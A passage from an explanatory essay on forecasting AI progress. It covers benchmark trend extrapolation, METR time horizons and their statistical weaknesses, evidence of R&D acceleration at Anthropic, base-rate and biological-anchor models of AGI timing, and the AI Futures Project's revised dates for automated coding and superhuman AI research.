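| Benchmark | Step the median forecast implied | Actual step |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 3.49 | 3.52 |
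| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.79 | 1.24 |

Some participants based their Cybench predictions on the test's difficulty instead of extrapolating from past scores, which Epoch AI lists among the likely reasons for their low forecast.

The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified may have a different cause. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, and the models it has tested have together solved only 87% of the full set. If the real ceiling is 90%, the right quantity to extend is ln(p/(0.9 − p)), and the actual step in 2025 becomes 1.73, almost what the forecasters expected. Ceilings are easy to forget, and some participants forecast a RE-Bench score above the maximum possible average of about 1.82.

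Log-odds make the trend line straighter, but equal increases in log-odds don't necessarily represent equal improvements in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and that no such scale exists for AI. This weakens inferences from a benchmark score to how capable AI will be in general, though forecasters can still predict the score itself, which anyone can check.

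### Task length as a common scale

METR tried to solve the problem of units by measuring tasks by the time they take people. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of the best AI agents had doubled about every seven months for six years. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang described the test as many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

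METR first times skilled people on each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four engineers typically attempt each one, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had to use an expert's estimate instead. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt. Finally METR fits a curve for each agent:

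ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The left side is the same log-odds scale as before. The number α measures the agent's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right side equals zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), because 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. When β is small, success fades slowly as tasks get longer, and the two horizons are far apart.

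People often misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a new hire, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

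The doubling time depends on which models and tasks are used to estimate it. METR (2026) released a larger task suite in January 2026 and fitted the trend again.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |

Under the previous suite, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days. Most of the change came from the choice of tasks, which lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. Even on one suite and one set of models, METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or between 23-fold and about 110-fold growth in two years.

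Small differences in the doubling time change a forecast greatly because the doubling time determines the exponent. Over 24 months, a four-month doubling time gives six doublings, or 64-fold growth, while a seven-month one gives 3.4 doublings, or about 11-fold. METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos in May 2026. Starting from there, 24 months of growth leads to about 200 hours, or five working weeks, with a four-month doubling time, and about 33 hours, less than one working week, with a seven-month one.

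The choice of doubling time matters less for nearer dates. When the LEAP panel answered questions in spring 2026, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. It would reach eight hours in early 2027 if the four-month trend continued, and in autumn 2027 if the seven-month trend did. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. The forecasters either expected the trend to slow sharply or did not extend it.

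METR prefers an exponential curve to an S-shaped one that eventually levels off. The two look the same at the beginning, so METR warns that until growth slows, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that none exists.

### Problems with the scale

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether a tenfold increase in human time always means the same increase in difficulty. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their version also predicted held-out results better under proper scoring rules.

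GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, so the best models passed through that easy range during the years from which METR takes its faster doubling times. Some of the speed may come from the range being easy rather than from the models improving faster. If so, a forecast that extends the trend past 30 minutes is too fast. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which appears in the estimates and is not an assumption of the method.

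Evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks it estimates at eight hours or more. In January its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artifact.

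*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original plot included only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, and that descriptions of their topics were public. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which companies already train their models on. Such targeted training would raise a model's measured time horizon more than its general ability. Measuring time horizons on other kinds of task gives some protection against this. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did so for areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, although the data for many of these areas were weaker.

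In a larger revision in November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on the earlier plot and that growth remained exponential for some abilities, while models stayed weaker on work that needs judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

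### How wide the interval should be

Anyone who extends a fitted line should also give a range. The standard 95% prediction interval for a new point at time x₀ is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here ŷ is the height of the line at x₀, n is the number of past points, x̄ is their average date, and s is the typical distance between the points and the line. The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and is larger when there are few points. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new point itself, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and grows with the square of the distance between x₀ and x̄.

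Suppose a company releases a model every four months, time horizons double every four months on average, and individual models typically fall half a doubling above or below the trend line. The table gives the 95% interval for future time horizons, as a multiple of the trend line's value at the latest release.

| Past models on the line | 12 months ahead (central forecast 8-fold) | 24 months ahead (central forecast 64-fold) |
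|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 to 41 | 7 to 590 |
| 18 | 3.4 to 19 | 26 to 160 |

A trend fitted to only six models can't rule out either a near-stall or growth nine times faster than the central forecast. With eighteen models, the range narrows to a factor of about 2.5 in each direction, but in practice the additional models are older. Adding the models from 2019 to 2022 gives a longer, more precisely estimated trend with a seven-month doubling time, which may no longer apply.

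The formula also assumes that the points scatter independently around a single straight line and that this line continues into the future. Plots of record-setting models violate the first assumption, because they include a model only if it beats every earlier one. The second assumption matters more, because the interval accounts for uncertainty about where the line lies but not for the chance that the line will bend, no matter how many points there are.

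A forecaster has to add that chance by hand. Suppose, in the 18-model case, there is a 60% chance that the four-month doubling continues, a 20% chance that it slows to seven months after the first year, and a 20% chance that it speeds up to two months after the first year. Over the two years, the slower path gives 26-fold growth, at the bottom of the 95% interval, and the faster path gives 512-fold growth, more than three times the top of the interval. The chance of ending above the interval rises from 2.5% to about 21%.

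The 20% figures are judgements, but we can check them roughly against the past. The pace of progress has arguably changed clearly twice since 2019, with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and at Anthropic around October 2025. If such changes happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any two-year period is a little over 40%. Both changes were accelerations, so splitting the 40% evenly between faster and slower progress may understate the chance of acceleration, though two cases are little evidence.

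### The acceleration at Anthropic

The evidence for the second change comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. According to Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which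 employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because they had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to "check METR's work" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

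In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up its own development), the blogger Zvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could still support the view that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that view hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forecaster who relies on public scores may therefore notice a break in the trend several months late.

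The comparison also has weaknesses. METR acknowledged that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. Their finding is compatible with METR's on training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and AI agents, but it means that less of the change could be due to AI-assisted research.

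Growth in industry-wide totals can also mislead, because it can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. If one company starts with revenue of 5 that triples every year and another starts with revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.8-fold in the second and 7.8-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The trend in record benchmark scores can steepen in the same way when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. METR's estimate avoids this problem because it follows a single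 company.

If the acceleration is real and lasts, long extrapolations become almost useless. Doubling the pace shortens a four-month doubling time to two months and raises growth over 24 months from 64-fold to about 4,100-fold. METR's range of speed-ups, from 1.3 to 3, gives growth of about 220-fold to 260,000-fold. No list of tasks extends that far, and even the lower figure assumes that the speed-up stays constant for two years. The speed-up could also keep growing as better AI models do more of the research, a possibility that forecasters handle with a different kind of forecasting model. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

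### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's main objection is that all these trend lines are based on tests, and real work is much messier. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. Naam calculates from these figures that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's test are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that the gap is widening.

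METR's research found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying only on automatic checks. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests, for reasons such as code quality.

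The training that raises benchmark scores fastest could also widen the gap between tests and real work. Training that rewards correct answers has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the work. According to Newsroom America, this training is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's failed attempt to get useful new tests from AI models is consistent with this, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

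A trend's slope can be right even when its level is wrong. METR's original paper says that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents would still complete a large share of software tasks that take humans days or weeks. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Some of the gap also comes from how the human times are defined. METR's times are for newcomers, and by the estimate Naam cites, specialists might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are for its own specialists, a 16-minute task there could take more than two and a half hours on METR's scale, leaving only about a threefold gap.

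This reply fails if performance on real work improves more slowly than benchmark scores, so the growth in the company data matters more than the level. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rates rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks estimated to take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, these are gains of 1.05 and 1.28, so by this measure agents improved faster on the longer tasks.

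Putting these four percentages into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a rough picture of both horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% reliability, agents' performance on real research work inside OpenAI improved about as fast as on METR's benchmark, but at 80% it hardly improved, which agrees with Naam. The agents' success rate now falls more slowly as tasks get longer (β fell from 0.69 to 0.46), so they have gained much more on long tasks than on reliability. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate to 15-minute tasks from a line fitted to tasks of two hours or more.

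In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. It expects that horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons on its own tests do. The OpenAI figures are a reason to doubt that the trends would also be similar on real work.

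Growth at 80% may be slow partly because researchers give agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. The mix of work also affects the success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

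How success is defined can also inflate the figures. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention.

This dispute greatly affects forecasts of when agents will finish a full working day's research with 80% reliability. OpenAI's 16 minutes would reach eight hours in about two years if the doubling time is five months, but would take more than seven years if it is 19 months.

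## Estimating when a threshold will be crossed

Forecasters can extend a trend line to estimate when models will reach a given benchmark score. To estimate the arrival of AGI the same way, they also have to know what score would be enough, and nobody has seen a system that reached it. Some forecasters therefore ignore the technology and reason only from how long people have tried and failed to build AGI. Others guess how much of some measurable quantity AGI would require, then estimate when that much will be available.

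### Counting the years of failure

The barest method, the rule of succession, goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which comes to 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, n + m failures in a row have a chance of 1/(n + m + 1). After n failures, the chance that the next m years also fail is the ratio of the two, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which leaves

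m/(n + m + 1)

as the chance of success within m years.

By 2026, 70 years had passed since the Dartmouth meeting. The rule gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years, and reaches 50% only after another 71 years, in 2097. But the rule doesn't specify when to start counting.

| Start of the count | Years without success by 2026 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
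| 1943, first mathematical model of a neural network | 83 | 11% |
| 1956, Dartmouth meeting | 70 | 12% |
| 2012, a neural network wins the ImageNet contest | 14 | 40% |
| 2020, GPT-3 | 6 | 59% |

A forecaster who thinks that nothing before large neural networks had a real chance can defend an estimate of 40%, and one who sees nothing special about 2012 can defend 12%. The length of a trial matters much less, since counting in decades gives 11% and counting in months gives 12.5%.

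The rule works worst before any failures have happened. With n = 0 it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so someone who applied it in 1956 would have been 91% sure of AGI by 1966, which is more confident than even Simon was.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fixed this in a report on what he called semi-informative priors. He kept the arithmetic but chose the first-year chance, f, himself. The chance of success within m years becomes m/(1/f − 1 + n + m), which is Laplace's formula when f is one half. To choose f, Davidson looked at how often comparable efforts had succeeded. His comparison classes included technologies that a serious scientific field had tried to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. He considered values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable and settled on about 1/300.

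After 70 years of failure, an f of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of success in the next ten years, and the two ends of his range give 0.9% and 5.6%. The choice of comparison class therefore changes the estimate about sixfold, while the failures have little effect. With f at 1/300, they lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/72.

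Calendar years are also an uneven unit of effort, since a few dozen people worked on AI around 1960 and many thousands do now. Davidson tried counting a trial each time the field's total research effort, or the compute of its largest training run, grew by 1%. A year in which compute grows fivefold then contains about 162 trials, and a year of 40% growth contains 34. Weighing the different versions together, he put the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

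Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how capable AI systems were, so these figures are a poor forecast for anyone who has that evidence. They are more useful as a check on excessive doubt. Someone who calls AGI within a decade a one-in-a-million event needs a specific reason, because even a long record of failure leaves a chance of a few per cent.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague, did use evidence about the technology. Her 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

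In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the amount, so she used reference points from biology. A human brain performs something like 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 32, so a lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. She estimated that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history leading to humans had performed about 10⁴¹. Her estimates for training a network with as many parameters as the brain has connections, or as many as the human genome has bytes, fell between these two figures. She gave brain-sized networks 65% of her weight, the lifetime figure 5%, and evolution and the genome 10% each. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

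Next she estimated how fast the supply of compute would grow. Developers can spend more on a training run, buy more operations per dollar as chips improve, and find algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying the growth from all three gives the growth in effective compute, which is the amount available adjusted for how efficiently people use it. She expected spending to double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP, and the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years.

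The time until supply meets the requirement is the gap between them divided by the growth rate of supply, with both measured in orders of magnitude. A gap of six orders of magnitude closes in six years if supply grows by one order of magnitude a year, and in twelve years if it grows by half an order of magnitude a year. Cotra repeated the calculation for every possible requirement. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the total probability assigned to requirements that supply has met by then. In a 2022 account of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

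### What the report got right and wrong

Alexander revisited the subject in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that the premises had held up. Improvement since 2020 had come from building giant data centres, and developers could express better algorithms as a multiple of compute. But he thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible, since most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

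To find where the forecasts went wrong, Alexander used a report card that John Crox published in 2025, which compared the growth rates assumed by Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. Both were close on spending and the price of compute, which is impressive for forecasts made before the data-centre boom. Neither accounted for companies training their models for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be about 30% a year and Epoch AI measured at about 200%.

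The original inputs imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the measured ones imply 10.7-fold, so the measured inputs give an earlier date for reaching a given level of effective compute.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Factors of ten per year | Years to close a gap of six factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 15 |
| Original, with measured algorithmic progress | 5.8-fold | 0.76 | 8 |
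| All as measured | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 6 |

Correcting that one input removes seven of the nine excess years.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times fewer operations, equivalent to a halving every 16 months, or efficiency growth of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, arguing that researchers can improve fastest on a narrow test that they optimise directly, and that a transformative model might require progress on several separate problems.

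On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the gap between 30% and 200% came from Cotra's own adjustment, and the rest came from the source. Her reasons for caution were sensible, but they led her to adjust in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy goal by 2019, and researchers had already made the simple improvements, but they still had plenty left to find at the frontier.

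This assessment covers only half of the model, because nobody can score the biological requirements until somebody builds the system in question. Alexander thinks the anchors match how far AI still seems to have to go, but that is an impression. The lowest anchor, based on a human lifetime, has already failed. If the measured pace has held since 2020, when GPT-3 used about 10²³ operations, the largest runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. That is a hundred thousand times the lifetime figure, and AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

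### Whether the anchors carry information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works". He argued that the brain and a computer program use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also noted that the approach put AGI about thirty years away, as forecasters had habitually done.

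Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had already defended a more modest use of the report in November 2021. He thought it could bound the date of transformative AI without pinpointing it. Evolution produced human intelligence by a blind search, so developers who could afford as much computation as that search used, about 10⁴¹ operations, would probably succeed even without good ideas. The year when they can afford it is therefore a soft upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky's objection barely weakens this argument, because a much better algorithm would only bring the date forward. A more serious weakness is that evolution also had a whole planet as its training environment, and simulating one would take additional computation.

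Cotra's anchors span 17 factors of ten. Supply would take 43 years to cross that range at the original growth rate, but less than 17 at the measured rate. It would then pass even the evolution anchor around 2038. Spending cannot keep growing at the recent pace for that long, so the actual date is later. Still, faster growth has made the choice between anchors less important than it was in 2020, which weakens Yudkowsky's objection without answering it.

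Cruder versions of the method have also aged surprisingly well. In 1999, Moravec moved his date for human-level AI to 2040. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of it by 2028 since 2001. The AI Futures Project judged in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that these early forecasts, along with Kurzweil's, held up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. But all three men compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain, which Cotra considered incomplete because it leaves out the computation needed for training. A simple method can come close to the right date when its errors cancel, and since AGI has not arrived under most definitions, nobody yet knows how close these dates were.

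### Adding feedback

Cotra assumed that the inputs to AI would keep growing at rates set by people. In 2023 Davidson published a model in which AI changes those rates. Astral Codex Ten describes two feedback loops in the model. Investors pay for larger training runs after seeing impressive demonstrations, and AI systems do some of the research that improves the next systems.

Davidson represented the research loop by dividing the work of improving chips and software into many tasks, some easier to automate than others. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of them. The important setting is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. The model converts the combined work of people and AI into better software, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks.

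Whether this runs away depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let S be the efficiency of the software and E the research effort, and suppose that

growth rate of S = a · E^λ / S^β,

where a is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress extra effort buys, and β measures how much harder each improvement is than the last. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as S rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then more efficient software runs more AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ − β). It accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller.

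With Davidson's own settings, his model predicts AGI around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra's. Updating the settings for the growth that Epoch AI measured moves the date to around 2030. Epoch AI's GATE, a similar model that adds the wider economy, gives 2034 at its median settings. According to Sarma and colleagues, the output of Davidson's model depends largely on the rate at which AI can automate research tasks. They also point out that nobody has systematically replicated either his model or Cotra's. His work is most valuable for identifying what people disagree about. For example, two forecasters who accept the same growth in compute can still predict dates years apart because they disagree about how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

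### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project extends METR's time horizons to the level at which AI could replace programmers, instead of using the brain as its reference point. It also models how automation changes the speed of progress along the way. Its first milestone is the automated coder, a system that an AI company would value so much that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary too. That requires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

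In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. This change affects the estimated crossing date less than a plausible change in the doubling time would. From the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May 2026, a year of about 2,000 working hours is 9.3 doublings away, or 37 months at a four-month doubling time. Reaching three years of work would take only six months longer. A seven-month doubling time would add 28 months to the one-year estimate.

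The predicted date also depends on the shape of the curve. The group prefers a trend in which each doubling takes less time than the last, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length has an unlimited time horizon. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the one before, the 37 months would become 25. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that replacing his accelerating curve with a plain exponential would make his predicted date for the automated coder five years later.

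That month the group also published a model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous one had. The change came more from corrections to the model than from new evidence. For example, the old version had assumed that if AI doubled the effectiveness of software research, progress would stay twice as fast for good. The new version allowed for ideas getting harder to find and for experiments having to wait for computing power. At its median settings, improving research taste could not sustain an explosion by itself, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last. Under the old settings, each had taken about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months on the old settings and 13 years on the new ones. The group was far from sure of this, and doublings sped up in 38% of its simulations.

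In August 2026 the group added a simpler way to estimate when the threshold will be crossed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the estimated date is May 2028.

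The guess about present uplift is the least certain of the three. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4. If the other two guesses stay the same, the threshold is crossed in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and in September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

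Revenue provided a third estimate. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates, because one person chose the settings for all three methods and the methods share much of the same model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

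| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians don't show how uncertain some of the forecasters were. In December 2025 Lifland's range for the automated coder, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from mid-2027 to 2085. His range for superintelligence, which the group defines as a system far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task, must have ended no earlier, because superintelligence comes after the automated coder. By August his range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. The three share a model, and their earliest plausible dates fall within five months of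 each other, but their latest are spread over forty years. The late dates depend on how much probability each forecaster assigns to flaws in the model and obstacles it omits. Lifland assigns the most, partly because he did so with the previous model and was glad he had.

Newspapers mostly reported a single year. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the AI Futures Project's new prediction for superintelligence. The project objected that such articles had treated the default run on its website, which used Lifland's median settings, as Kokotajlo's view. A run with every setting at its median can also give a different date from the median of all the simulations.

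The group changed its dates most abruptly in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Lifland's previous median was around 2030. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

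They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks it automates gave late 2027. They also reran the full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in these simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because growth between the two points was slower.

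This filtering may mislead. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to such a speed-up, so the surviving simulations have unusual settings. If the model missed the acceleration because its structure is wrong, these simulations match the data for the wrong reasons and may be poor guides to the following year. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, but most of their evidence comes from one company, either through METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own staff and figures. An error there would shift nearly all the dates together.

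Others who accept METR's findings have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also thinks many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

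### How much definitions explain

In spring 2026, the LEAP experts' forecast date for AGI was 2050 if it arrives this century, and the late 2050s without that condition. At about the same time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts was around mid-2029, and Lifland's was around mid-2033.

LEAP's AGI has to beat only 90% of professionals, while the AI Futures Project's milestone has to match the very best, so on ability alone LEAP's date should be earlier, not later. LEAP's conditions on price, commercial release and the panel's own agreement do delay it. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which the panel did not assume.

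Sarma and colleagues note that American factories needed two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity. A delay that long would close the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, but LEAP's question requires only a commercial product and general agreement about it, not higher productivity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A delay of a few years seems plausible, and five would be generous. The two forecasts would still be about twenty years apart. A long international pause could add more delay, but few forecasters consider one the most likely outcome.

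A commenter on Astral Codex Ten sees this as a reason to stop asking for dates, arguing that people before the Industrial Revolution would have learned more by working out which industries would change first than by guessing the year. Questions about nearer milestones do help with the present disagreement. The LEAP experts' forecast for the eight-hour time horizon doesn't depend on what counts as intelligence, yet it is still years later than METR's trends imply. The experts seem to expect much slower progress, which probably explains more of their 2050 forecast for AGI than their definition of AGI does.

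## Detailed scenarios and how they have been graded

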